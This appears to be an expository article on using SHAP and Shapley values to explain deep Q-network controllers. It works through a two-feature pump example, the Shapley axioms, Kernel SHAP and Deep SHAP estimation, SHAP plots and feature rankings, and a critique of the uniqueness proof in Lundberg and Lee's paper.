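# SHAP feature attributions for deep Q-network controllers, and what their ranking shows

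## Deep Q-networks and Shapley values

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that controls a machine or plays a game by scoring every available action and taking the one with the highest score. Each score, or Q-value, is a prediction of the reward that will follow. Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they are a way to divide what a group earns together among its members. SHAP, a method for explaining a model's output, treats the network's inputs as the members of the group and divides a Q-value among them.

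People want such explanations because reinforcement learning, which trains a DQN, produces a working controller but no explanation of why it acts as it does. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, see this as a barrier in safety-critical settings. They ask whether an operator who cannot understand a controller's decisions should trust it with a nuclear fusion reactor.

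### The controller

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. In many control problems the state is a short list of numbers called features, such as a tank level, a queue length or the speed of a vehicle. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state.

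A good policy has to look past the next reward, since an action that costs something now may pay off later. The quantity to maximise is therefore the discounted return from time $t$ onward,

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 in each of the next three steps and nothing afterwards gives a return of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$.

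The Q-function of a policy $\pi$ gives the expected return for each pair of a state and an action:

$$q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[G_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a\right].$$

In words, this is the return to expect on average if the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy from then on. For the best possible policy, the Q-function (written $Q^*$) satisfies an identity called the Bellman equation:

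$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \mid s,a\right].$$

The value of an action is the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action in the state $s'$ it leads to. Anyone who knew $Q^*$ could act perfectly by always taking the action with the highest value in the current state, called the greedy action.

Nobody knows $Q^*$ at the start, so the controller has to learn it. Q-learning, an algorithm that the computer scientist Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, starts with arbitrary estimates and corrects one of them after every step. When action $a$ in state $s$ earns a reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the algorithm works out a better-informed estimate, $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, and moves the old one part of the way towards it:

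$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[y - Q(s,a)\right].$$

The bracket holds the gap between the two estimates, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how much of that gap to close. Suppose the current estimate is 10, the action earns a reward of 1, and the highest estimate in the next state is 12. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the better-informed estimate is $1 + 0.9 \times 12 = 11.8$. The gap is 1.8, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the current estimate moves from 10 to 10.18. The 12 is itself an estimate, so the algorithm learns its estimates partly from other estimates.

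A table with a separate entry for each state and action quickly becomes impractical, because there are too many states and nothing learned about one entry carries over to similar ones. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table with a neural network, which they called a deep Q-network, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The network took the last four screen images of an Atari video game, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and learned to play from the reward signal alone. It beat all earlier methods on six of the seven games tested and a human expert on three.

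Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to shrink the squared gap $(y - Q(s,a;\theta))^2$, where the target $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$ is computed with an earlier copy of the weights, $\theta^-$. The targets therefore change as the network does, unlike the labels in ordinary supervised learning, which are fixed before training starts. Successive screens are also very similar, which makes them poor training data when used in order. Mnih and colleagues therefore stored past steps in a replay memory and trained on random samples from it. During training, the controller followed an $\epsilon$-greedy rule, taking a random action with a small probability $\epsilon$ to keep exploring and the greedy action otherwise.

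A DQN takes only the state as input and has one output per action, so a single pass gives the scores for all actions. Some earlier designs also took the action as input, so they had to run the network once per action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that an environment with six actions needs a network with six outputs, and that, apart from exploration, the chosen action is the index of the largest output.

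Each of those outputs is a prediction that can be systematically wrong. If two actions are both truly worth 10 but the network estimates them at 9 and 11, the maximum used in the training target is 11, and the error feeds into the next round of estimates. *Low Precision Policy Distillation with Application to Low-Power, Real-time Sensation-Cognition-Action Loop* (2018) describes the usual remedy, Double DQN, which prevents overoptimistic estimates by using one network to select an action and another to evaluate it. Q-values may also be in different units from the game score. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training, so that the same settings would work for games with very different scoring. A Q-value of 10 in their network therefore does not mean an expected ten points in the game.

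The choice of action depends only on how the Q-values in a state compare with one another. Suppose a driving controller's network outputs 50 for braking and 49 for coasting in one state, and 5 and 4 in another. The predicted returns differ about tenfold, but braking leads by 1 in both states, so the controller brakes in both. Adding any constant to every output in a state leaves the greedy action unchanged. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) builds this distinction into the network, with one part that estimates the value of the state, $V(s)$, and another that estimates the advantage of each action, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Because $V(s)$ is the same for every action, the greedy action depends only on the advantages.

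### Dividing a joint payoff

Cooperative game theory starts from a set $N$ of $n$ players. Any subset of them is a coalition, and a characteristic function $v$ assigns each coalition $K$ a number $v(K)$. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines $v(K)$ as the amount the coalition can be sure of winning whatever the remaining players do. If all the players work together, they earn $v(N)$, and the problem is to decide how much of it each player should get.

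Beechey and colleagues illustrate the problem with a parliament of 100 members. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, and party C has 2. Members always vote with their party, and a vote passes with a simple majority of 51. The characteristic function $v$ is 1 for a coalition that can pass a vote and 0 for one that cannot. No single party has 51 seats, but any two together have at least 51, so $v$ is 0 for the empty coalition and for single parties, and 1 for every pair and for all three together.

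Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, published his answer to the general problem in 1953, as *A value for n-person games* (reissued in 2009). Imagine the players entering a room one at a time, in random order, with every order equally likely. Each newcomer gets credit for the amount by which their arrival raises the coalition's worth, which is their marginal contribution. A player's Shapley value is the average of that credit over all orders:

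$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{O}\left[v\left(P_i^O \cup \{i\}\right) - v\left(P_i^O\right)\right],$$

where the sum runs over all $n!$ orders $O$, and $P_i^O$ is the set of players who enter before player $i$ in that order.

Three parties can join a coalition in six orders. In each order, the second party to join turns the coalition from losing to winning and so receives all the credit.

| Order of arrival | Party that completes the majority |
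|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

Each party completes the majority in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third. The party with 2 seats has the same value as each party with 49 because the Shapley value measures the difference a party makes to whether a vote passes, and under this rule all three are interchangeable. Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik applied the value to voting in a 1954 paper, which Roth reprinted in *The Shapley Value*.

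Many orders put the same players ahead of player $i$, and only the set of players already present affects the marginal contribution. Grouping the orders by that set gives the other common form of the formula:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{K \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|K|!\,(n-|K|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(K \cup \{i\}) - v(K)\right].$$

In the lecture notes *The Shapley Value*, Narahari (2012) interprets the fraction as the probability that exactly the members of $K$ come before player $i$ in a random order. With three players, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one, and 1/3 for the coalition of both other players. Party C adds 1 to A alone, 1 to B alone, and nothing to the empty coalition or to A and B together, so its value is $1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3$, as before.

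Players receive unequal shares when their roles differ. In one of Narahari's examples, player 1 and at least one of the other two players can together earn 300. Player 1 alone earns nothing, and neither does any coalition without player 1. Player 2 adds 300 only when joining right after player 1 and before player 3, which happens in one of the six possible orders, so player 2's value is 300/6 = 50. Player 3's value is also 50 by the same reasoning, and player 1 receives the remaining 200.

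### Four axioms and one solution

Averaging over orders of arrival is one recipe among many. Its special standing comes from a proof that it is the only recipe with certain properties, which game theorists now usually present as four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to everything there is to divide, $\sum_i \phi_i(v) = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's share is the same weighted sum of their shares in those two, $\phi_i(\alpha u + \beta v) = \alpha\phi_i(u) + \beta\phi_i(v)$.
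- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them receive the same share.
- Nullity: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.

Linearity is the least obvious of these fairness requirements. Narahari motivates it with a cricket match in which a team's winnings depend on the coin toss. The winnings form one cooperative game if the team wins the toss and another if it loses. Linearity makes a player's expected share before the toss equal to the average of the player's shares in the two games, weighted by the probability of each outcome.

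Accounts differ on how many axioms the theorem needs. Shapley's 1967 paper lists three: symmetry, efficiency and additivity (the part of linearity that concerns sums). Three are enough in Narahari's version of the original proof because its "carrier" axiom covers both efficiency and nullity. It requires any group that includes every player who ever makes a difference to divide the whole payoff among its own members. Beechey and colleagues state efficiency in its plain form and then mistakenly remark that nullity follows from the other three axioms. Dividing the payoff equally among all players, whatever they do, satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry but violates nullity. If a fourth party with no seats were added to the parliament, equal division would give it a quarter of the credit.

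The proof of uniqueness is short enough to follow in outline. Take any coalition $D$ and consider the simple game $w_D$, which is worth 1 to a coalition that contains all of $D$ and 0 to any other. Players outside $D$ never make a difference, so by nullity they get nothing. The members of $D$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets $1/|D|$. The axioms leave no freedom in these simple games. Every game with $v(\emptyset) = 0$ is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way, and linearity then fixes the shares in that game too. The parliament, for instance, is

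$$v = w_{AB} + w_{AC} + w_{BC} - 2w_{ABC},$$

where the last term corrects for counting the full parliament three times. Party A's share is $1/2 + 1/2 + 0 - 2/3 = 1/3$.

Neyman (1989) showed in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that this argument works even if the axioms are applied only to the game in question, the smaller games played by some of its players, and the sums and differences of these. This partly answers the objection that the argument relies on games other than the one being studied.

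The theorem takes the characteristic function as given, though. Shapley's 1953 paper lists among its inherited assumptions that this function adequately represents the game, and the proof does not establish that it does. Suppose the same parliament, with the same seats, required a two-thirds majority. A and B could then pass a vote only together, and C's two votes would never help anyone, so the Shapley values would become one half, one half and zero. Both divisions satisfy all four axioms, each for its own game, so the axioms cannot determine which game to analyse.

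To apply Shapley values to a DQN, an engineer treats the features as the players and the Q-value of one action as the payoff, and chooses a rule for what the network would output if only some features were known. The calculation gives each feature a number, by which the engineer can rank the features. This ranking may not show which features matter most in the controller's decisions, because the payoff is a predicted return for one action, while the controller chooses an action by comparing several such predictions. The numbers also depend on the rule for unknown features. What, then, can we infer about a controller from the ranking?

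## How SHAP divides a Q-value among features

The ranking comes from a calculation that is short enough to do by hand for a small controller. Imagine a pump that fills a water tank. Its DQN has two input features. The first, $x_1$, is +1 when the tank level is comfortable and −1 when it is low. The second, $x_2$, is +1 when power is cheap and −1 when it is dear. The features are independent and both values of each are equally likely, so the pump spends a quarter of its time in each of four states. The network has one output for running the pump and one for stopping it:

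$$Q(\text{run}) = 10 + 6x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$$

$$Q(\text{stop}) = 10 + 6x_1 - x_2 + 2x_1x_2$$

The term $2x_1x_2$ is an interaction, so the effect of each feature depends on the value of the other. In the state (1, 1), with a comfortable tank and cheap power, Q(run) is 19 and Q(stop) is 17, so the controller runs the pump.

### From one state to a set of contributions

To compute SHAP values, an engineer first picks a state and one output of the network, such as the state (1, 1) and the output for running the pump. If the network has several outputs, the SHAP software package returns a separate set of values for each, or only for the highest outputs if the user requests that. A DQN's highest output is the Q-value of the greedy action, so if the user explains only the highest output, the action being explained can change from one state to the next.

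Next come the background data, a sample of states that supplies values for features treated as unknown. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, explain why the method needs them: most models cannot handle arbitrary missing inputs. A DQN expects a number in every input, so "power price unknown" has to become an average over possible power prices. For a coalition $K$ of known features, the usual rule is

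$$v(K) = \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s_K, X_{\bar{K}}; a)\right],$$

where $s_K$ holds the known features at their values in the chosen state, and $X_{\bar{K}}$ holds the remaining features at values drawn from the background data. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with a different average, over the unknown features *given* the known ones, and reach the rule above by assuming that features are independent. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, also condition on the known features, using the states that the controller visits under its own policy. The two rules agree for the pump, whose features really are independent, but can disagree when features are correlated, which is the subject of a dispute taken up later.

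With the four pump states as background data, the coalitions have these values at (1, 1):

| Known features | States averaged over | Value for run | Value for stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All four | 10 | 10 |
| $x_1$ only | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (19 + 13)/2 = 16 | (17 + 15)/2 = 16 |
| $x_2$ only | (1, 1) and (−1, 1) | (19 + 3)/2 = 11 | (17 + 1)/2 = 9 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 19 | 17 |

The last step averages each feature's marginal contribution over the two orders in which the features can become known. For the run output, if the tank level comes first, it raises the value from 10 to 16, and the power price then adds 3. If the power price comes first, it adds 1, and the tank level then adds 8. The tank level's SHAP value is therefore (6 + 8)/2 = 7, and the power price's is (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Added to the starting value of 10, they give the output of 19. The interaction adds 2 in this state, and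 each feature gets half of it.

For the stop output, the tank level again contributes 6 or 8, so its SHAP value is 7. The power price subtracts 1 if it comes first and adds 1 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0, and the total is 10 + 7 + 0 = 17. The output still depends on the power price, since Q(stop) would fall from 17 to 15 if power became expensive while the tank stayed comfortable. The SHAP value is 0 because the price's own effect and its half of the interaction happen to cancel out at (1, 1).

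### The base value and the sign

The starting value of 10 is the base value, the average Q-value of the chosen action over the background data. Each action has its own base value and contributions. The two base values are equal here only because of how the formulas are written. Adding 5 to Q(stop) in every state would raise its base value to 15 without changing its contributions.

The base value of 10 is not the Q-value of a neutral or typical state, since Q(run) is always 19, 13, 3 or 5. It also depends on the background sample. If an engineer collected background data only while the tank was comfortable, the base value for running the pump would be 16. At (1, 1), the tank level would then contribute 0 and the power price would contribute 3. The network and the state would be the same, but the contributions would explain the gap between 16 and 19 instead of the gap between 10 and 19.

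SHAP values are in units of predicted return. A value of 7 means that the feature accounts for 7 units of the difference between this prediction and the average one. A negative value means that the feature lowers the prediction relative to the base value. In the state (−1, 1), with a low tank and cheap power, Q(run) is only 3, and the contributions are −7 for the tank level and 0 for the power price. The −7 is as large in magnitude as any contribution in the pump example, so it does not mean that the tank level is unimportant. Nor does it show on its own that a low tank counts against running the pump, since a feature can lower the Q-values of all actions at once.

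Beechey and colleagues' 2023 paper has an example of a negative contribution in a small grid, where a controller loses 1 point per move and gains 10 on reaching the goal. In four equally likely squares, the predicted returns for moving north are 8, 8, 9 and 9, so the base value is 8.5. Knowing that the controller is in the row further from the goal lowers the prediction to 8, whether or not the column is known. The row therefore has a SHAP value of −0.5 points of predicted return.

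### Kernel SHAP: fitting a regression to coalitions

Two features make four coalitions, and each further feature doubles the number. With 20 features there are 1,048,576 coalitions, and averaging each over 100 background states would take more than 100 million passes through the network to explain one output in one state. Engineers therefore usually estimate the SHAP values for controllers with more than a few features.

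Kernel SHAP, one of the estimators that Lundberg and Lee proposed, treats the task as a regression. It writes each coalition as a row $z$ of ones and zeros, with $z_i = 1$ if feature $i$ is known, and looks for the additive formula

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i z_i$$

that best fits the coalition values. The fit minimises the squared errors, giving a coalition with $|z|$ known features the weight

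$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}.$$

Lundberg and Lee proved that with this weighting the best-fitting coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. Very small and very large coalitions get the most weight. With ten features, for example, a coalition of one has a weight of 0.1 and a coalition of five about 0.0014. The formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, so in practice the fit must match both exactly. The intercept $\phi_0$ must equal the base value, and the contributions must add up to the output minus the base value.

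We can check this for the pump at (1, 1). For the run output, $\phi_0$ must be 10 and $\phi_1 + \phi_2$ must be 9. The single-feature coalitions have values of 16 and 11, which on their own would give $\phi_1 = 6$ and $\phi_2 = 1$. These add up to 7, which is 2 too few. The coalitions have equal weight, so the least-squares fit adds 1 to each attribution, giving $\phi_1 = 7$ and $\phi_2 = 2$, as before.

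SHAP reduces the computation by fitting the regression to a random sample of coalitions. By default, it allows 2,048 evaluations plus two for every feature. With 20 features that is 2,088, or about 0.2% of all coalitions. With 11 features or fewer, the default covers every coalition, so sampling is unnecessary. A version for the R programming language, described in R Documentation's *Kernel SHAP*, computes values for up to eight features that are exact for the chosen background data. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) points out that random draws with replacement can give inaccurate values even when there are as many draws as coalitions, although evaluating every coalition once would give the exact answer.

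Sampling preserves local accuracy, which is SHAP's name for efficiency, because the regression enforces the correct total, but the individual shares can still be wrong. Suppose the software draws two coalitions for the pump's run output and both contain only the tank level. The fit then gives 6 to the tank level and 3 to the power price. If both contain only the power price, the fit gives 8 to the tank level and 1 to the power price. Both pairs add up to 9, as the exact shares do, so checking the sum cannot detect the error.

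Sampled estimates can also violate consistency. Consistency requires that if a feature's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one model as in another, its SHAP value must also be at least as large. The tank level's marginal contributions at (1, 1) are 6 and 8 for both outputs of the pump controller, so its exact SHAP value is the same for both. By chance, sampling could give estimates of 6 for running and 8 for stopping.

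Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, studied the size of such errors and how to reduce them. They explained one prediction of a census-income model 250 times and split the error into bias, which would persist in the average over many runs, and variance, the scatter between runs. Nearly all of the error was variance, and they found the same pattern for further predictions and two other datasets. They could not prove that the original estimator is unbiased, but they recommend it over their own provably unbiased version because its estimates scatter much less. They also suggest drawing each coalition together with its complement. For the pump, one such pair contains both single-feature coalitions and gives the exact values. Because the error is mostly scatter, an engineer can roughly estimate its size by repeating the calculation with different random draws.

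Since version 0.47, SHAP's Kernel SHAP routine has by default selected ten features and set the contributions of all others to zero. For a controller with 20 features, at least ten zeros in the output would come from this setting. The contributions must still add up to the same total, so the ten selected features are also credited with whatever the others contributed. Repeating the calculation will not reveal these effects.

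The size of the background sample is another source of error. In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues measured this error in six simulated control tasks by comparing SHAP values based on 1 to 100 background states with values based on 1,000. When they drew the states at random, the error was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the sample size. Using the centres of clusters of similar states gave smaller errors, and five background states were enough by the study's criterion, which compares the error with the spread of the SHAP values. The controllers output continuous forces rather than Q-values, so the threshold of five may not carry over to a DQN. The small and large samples also came from the same pool of states, so the experiment tested how well a few states can represent that pool, but not whether the pool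 is the right one to compare against.

### Deep SHAP: passing differences back through the network

Kernel SHAP needs only the network's inputs and outputs. Deep SHAP also uses its internal structure, and is much faster as a result. It builds on DeepLIFT, a method that Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, designed to explain a network's output relative to its output for a chosen reference input. DeepLIFT runs the network on both inputs and records how much each unit's activation differs between them. It then works backwards from the output and gives each connection a multiplier, which is the contribution to the output difference divided by the input difference:

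$$m_{\Delta x \Delta t} = \frac{C_{\Delta x \Delta t}}{\Delta x}.$$

Multipliers combine as derivatives do under the chain rule. The method multiplies them along each path from an input to the output, then adds the products from all paths. For a weighted sum, each input's multiplier is its weight. For a nonlinear unit with a single input, the "Rescale" rule sets the multiplier to the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input.

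A small network can reproduce the pump's run output in all four states. It uses two rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero:

$$Q(\text{run}) = 8 + 6x_1 + x_2 + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2).$$

To explain the state (1, 1) against the background state (−1, 1), note that only the tank level differs, by 2. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ rises from 0 to 2, and so does the output of the first ReLU, which therefore has a multiplier of 1. The second ReLU outputs 0 in both states and has a multiplier of 0. The tank level's total multiplier is 6 + 2 × 1 = 8, so its contribution is 8 × 2 = 16, the full difference between 19 and 3. Doing the same for every background state and averaging gives the following:

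| Background state | Q(run) there | Contribution of $x_1$ | Contribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 13 | 0 | 6 |
| (−1, 1) | 3 | 16 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 5 | 12 | 2 |
| Average | 10 | 7 | 2 |

The averages match the exact SHAP values. Comparing with one background state at a time is valid because SHAP values are an average of attributions that each use a single background sample, as *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) notes.

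Lundberg and Lee's original version of Deep SHAP used the average input as the only reference. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) rejects this for nonlinear models. In the pump network, for example, the average input is (0, 0), a combination that never occurs, and the network's output there is 8. The original Deep SHAP would then give a base value of 8 and contributions of 8 and 3. These add up to 19, but all three numbers are wrong if the aim is to explain the difference from the average Q-value.

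Even with a proper background sample, Deep SHAP is an approximation, and it matches the exact values for the pump partly because the example is symmetric. Shrikumar and colleagues show that the Rescale rule can mislead when a network computes the smaller of two inputs as $i_1 - \text{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2)$. If the inputs are 3 and 2 and the reference is zero for both, the output is 2. Neither input alone can raise the output from zero, and whichever is added second contributes the full 2, so each has a Shapley value of 1. The Rescale rule instead gives 2 to the smaller input and nothing to the larger one. They proposed the RevealCancel rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately, to reduce this kind of error.

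Deep SHAP thus keeps local accuracy, and SHAP's routine checks the sum by default. Deep SHAP also assigns zero to any feature that does not differ from the reference. But symmetry can fail, as it does in the minimum example, and consistency is no longer guaranteed. In return, the amount of computation grows with the number of background states rather than the number of coalitions. SHAP's developers recommend 100 to 1,000 background states, which makes the method practical even for the Atari network described earlier, which has 28,224 input pixels.

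Two SHAP analyses of the same controller can give different numbers even if neither has a bug. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, traces their differences to the characteristic function, the approximation algorithm and the assumptions under which each method is exact. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) recommends that people who publish Shapley values state how they removed features, which background distribution they used and how they estimated the values. For a DQN, a reader would also need to know which action's output the values explain.

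### Reading the plots

Engineers mostly see SHAP values in plots. A waterfall plot explains one output in one state. It starts from the base value at the bottom, and each row adds a contribution, moving the total right in red if it is positive or left in blue if it is negative. The top row ends at the network's output. SHAP sorts the features by the size of their contributions, with the smallest at the bottom, and merges the smallest into one row if there are too many to show. For the pump's run output at (1, 1), the plot would start at 10, move to 12 with the power price and end at 19 with the tank level.

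Each SHAP value is an average over all orders of adding the features, but the plot adds the values in a single order, by size. Its intermediate totals can therefore differ from the predictions made when only some features are known. For example, the total after adding the power price is 12, while the prediction when only the power price is known is 11.

A waterfall plot also cannot show how the output would change if a feature changed. The guide to SHAP's *waterfall plot* gives an example from a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For one person, a capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers the predicted chance. Only a second plot, of capital gain across many people, shows that low gains lower the prediction more than no gain does, and the guide leaves open why.

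A force plot shows the same information as a waterfall plot on a single horizontal line. Red segments represent features that push the prediction up from the base value, and blue segments represent features that push it down. Longer segments represent larger contributions. If the user supplies many states, SHAP stacks their force plots side by side, which can help the user follow a controller through an episode.

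Summary plots cover many states at once. In the most common type, the beeswarm plot, each feature has a row and each state adds one dot to every row. A dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the feature's own value was high or low. For the pump's run output, the tank level's row would have dots at −7, −5, 5 and 7, with the positive dots in the colour for a comfortable tank. The power price's row would have one dot each at −2 and 2, and two at 0.

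The order of the rows is what people usually mean by a SHAP ranking. By default, as the guide to SHAP's *beeswarm plot* explains, it follows the mean absolute SHAP value. For feature $i$ and action $a$ over $N$ states, this is

$$I_i(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\left|\phi_i^{(m)}(a)\right|,$$

where $\phi_i^{(m)}(a)$ is the feature's SHAP value in state $m$. A bar plot shows only these averages. For the pump's run output, the calculation covers four states:

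| State | Q(run) | SHAP value of $x_1$ | SHAP value of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 19 | 7 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | 13 | 5 | −2 |
| (−1, 1) | 3 | −7 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Mean absolute value | | 6 | 1 |

The tank level ranks first, with an average six times that of the other feature, and the stop output gives the same two averages. This ranking depends on taking absolute values before averaging. Beechey and colleagues' 2023 paper mentions a global score that averages the signed contributions, and for the pump that score is zero for both features because the positive and negative contributions cancel.

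Averaging favours features with a moderate effect in many states over those with a large effect in a few. A sensor that contributes 50 in one state out of 100 and nothing in the rest has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.5, so it ranks below a feature that contributes 1 in every state. The beeswarm guide suggests sorting by the largest absolute value to find features with rare but large effects, which would put the sensor first.

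## The case that the attributions are fair

Ranking features by SHAP value relies on one particular way of dividing a Q-value among the features. The usual defence is that no other way has the same desirable properties. Yin, Lu and Mei (2026), in *Explainable deep learning for healthcare workforce attrition*, write that SHAP has become the de facto standard for models of tabular data because its basis in game theory gives it three such properties: local accuracy, consistency and missingness. The argument comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017).

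### Three properties of an additive explanation

A complex model is hard to understand, so Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a second, simpler model that approximates the original for one input. They consider only models of the additive form that Kernel SHAP fits, $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$, where $z_i$ marks whether feature $i$ is present, and they show that six earlier methods also produce explanations of this form. The six include DeepLIFT, three methods based on Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a linear model to the original model's outputs near that input. These methods differ in how they choose the coefficients $\phi_i$ and how they represent absent features.

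Since the explanations all have the same form, we can ask which coefficients are best. Let $x'_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is present in the input $x$ and 0 if it is missing, and let $v_f(K)$ be the output assigned to coalition $K$ for a model $f$. Lundberg and Lee require three things:

- Local accuracy: the base value and the contributions add up to the model's output, $f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i x'_i$, where $\phi_0 = v_f(\emptyset)$.
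- Missingness: a feature missing from the input contributes nothing, so $x'_i = 0$ implies $\phi_i = 0$.
- Consistency: if $v_{f'}(K \cup \{i\}) - v_{f'}(K) \ge v_f(K \cup \{i\}) - v_f(K)$ for every coalition $K$ without $i$, then $\phi_i(f',x) \ge \phi_i(f,x)$.

Missingness is easy to confuse with nullity, which gives zero attribution to a feature that is present but never changes the output. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* calls nullity "missingness". In the 2017 sense, missingness places no constraint on the attributions for a DQN whose sensors all work, because every input has a value, so every $x'_i$ is 1.

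Consistency is the game-theoretic property of strong monotonicity, applied to models. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) notes that strong monotonicity discourages players from deliberately underperforming, since they can't gain by contributing less. A tank-level sensor can't choose to underperform, so explanations need consistency for a different reason. Engineers compare models, and they would be misled if a feature's SHAP value were lower in a model where the feature added more to the prediction in every coalition.

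Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive explanation has all three properties, and that its coefficients are the Shapley values of $v_f$. Their theorem assumes that $v_f$ has already been chosen, so it does not determine which background data to use. But anyone who accepts the three properties and the choice of $v_f$ must also accept the Shapley values, because any other additive explanation violates at least one of the properties.

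### The idea of the proof

The proof relies on a 1985 result by the game theorist H. Peyton Young, who showed that the Shapley value is the only division that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. Strong monotonicity replaces linearity and nullity in the older list of axioms.

A weaker condition, marginality, is enough for the proof. Under marginality, a player's share depends only on that player's own marginal contributions. Consistency implies marginality because, if a feature makes the same marginal contributions in two models, its value in each must be at least as large as in the other, so the two values are equal.

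For the pump controller, the argument takes only a few lines. In the state (1, 1), the tank level adds 6 or 8 to Q(run), depending on whether the power price is already known. Now imagine another network with the output

$$10 + 6x_1 + 6x_2 + 2x_1x_2.$$

Here both features add 6 or 8 at (1, 1). The output is 24 and the base value is 10, so the attributions must sum to 14, and by symmetry each feature gets 7. The tank level makes the same marginal contributions in both networks, so it must also get 7 in the pump controller. Local accuracy then leaves 2 for the power price. These are the SHAP values, derived here without averaging over orders.

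With more features, the proof needs a chain of such comparisons. Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, gives an example with three players, in which a single player earns nothing and larger coalitions earn the following:

| Coalition | First game | Second game | Third game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Players 1 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
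| All three | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The aim is to find player 2's share in the first game. In the third game, all players are interchangeable, so each gets 1. Player 3's marginal contributions are the same in the second game as in the third, so player 3 also gets 1 in the second game. Players 1 and 2 are interchangeable in the second game, so they split the remaining 3 equally and get 1.5 each. Player 2's marginal contributions are the same in the first game as in the second, so player 2's share in the first game is also 1.5. Pintér proves that such a chain of games exists for every game and every player.

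### Symmetry has to be assumed

The argument uses symmetry whenever it splits a payoff equally between interchangeable players, but Lundberg and Lee's theorem does not list symmetry as a condition. They call this axiom from Young's result "redundant in this setting", on the grounds that consistency implies it. Van Batenburg (2025) gives a counterexample in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, showing that it does not.

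The counterexample is a method that reveals the features in one fixed order and credits each with its marginal contribution in that order. If the tank level always comes first, the pump's contributions at (1, 1) are 6 and 3. They add up to 9, as local accuracy requires, and missingness holds because no feature is missing. Consistency holds too, because if every marginal contribution of a feature is at least as large in another model, so is the one this method uses. The opposite order gives 8 and 1, which also satisfy the three properties.

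A fixed order can also change a ranking. In van Batenburg's example, two features are worth 1 each alone and 3 together. Because they are interchangeable, each has a Shapley value of 1.5, but a fixed order gives 1 to whichever comes first and 2 to the other.

The online comment *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* makes the more general point that any weighted average over orders satisfies the three properties, provided the weights are the same for every model. It traces the error to a step in the 2017 proof that is valid only if feature names cannot affect the explanation. Such averages are well known in game theory, and according to *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), Weber proved that they are exactly the divisions that satisfy efficiency, linearity, nullity and a further monotonicity condition.

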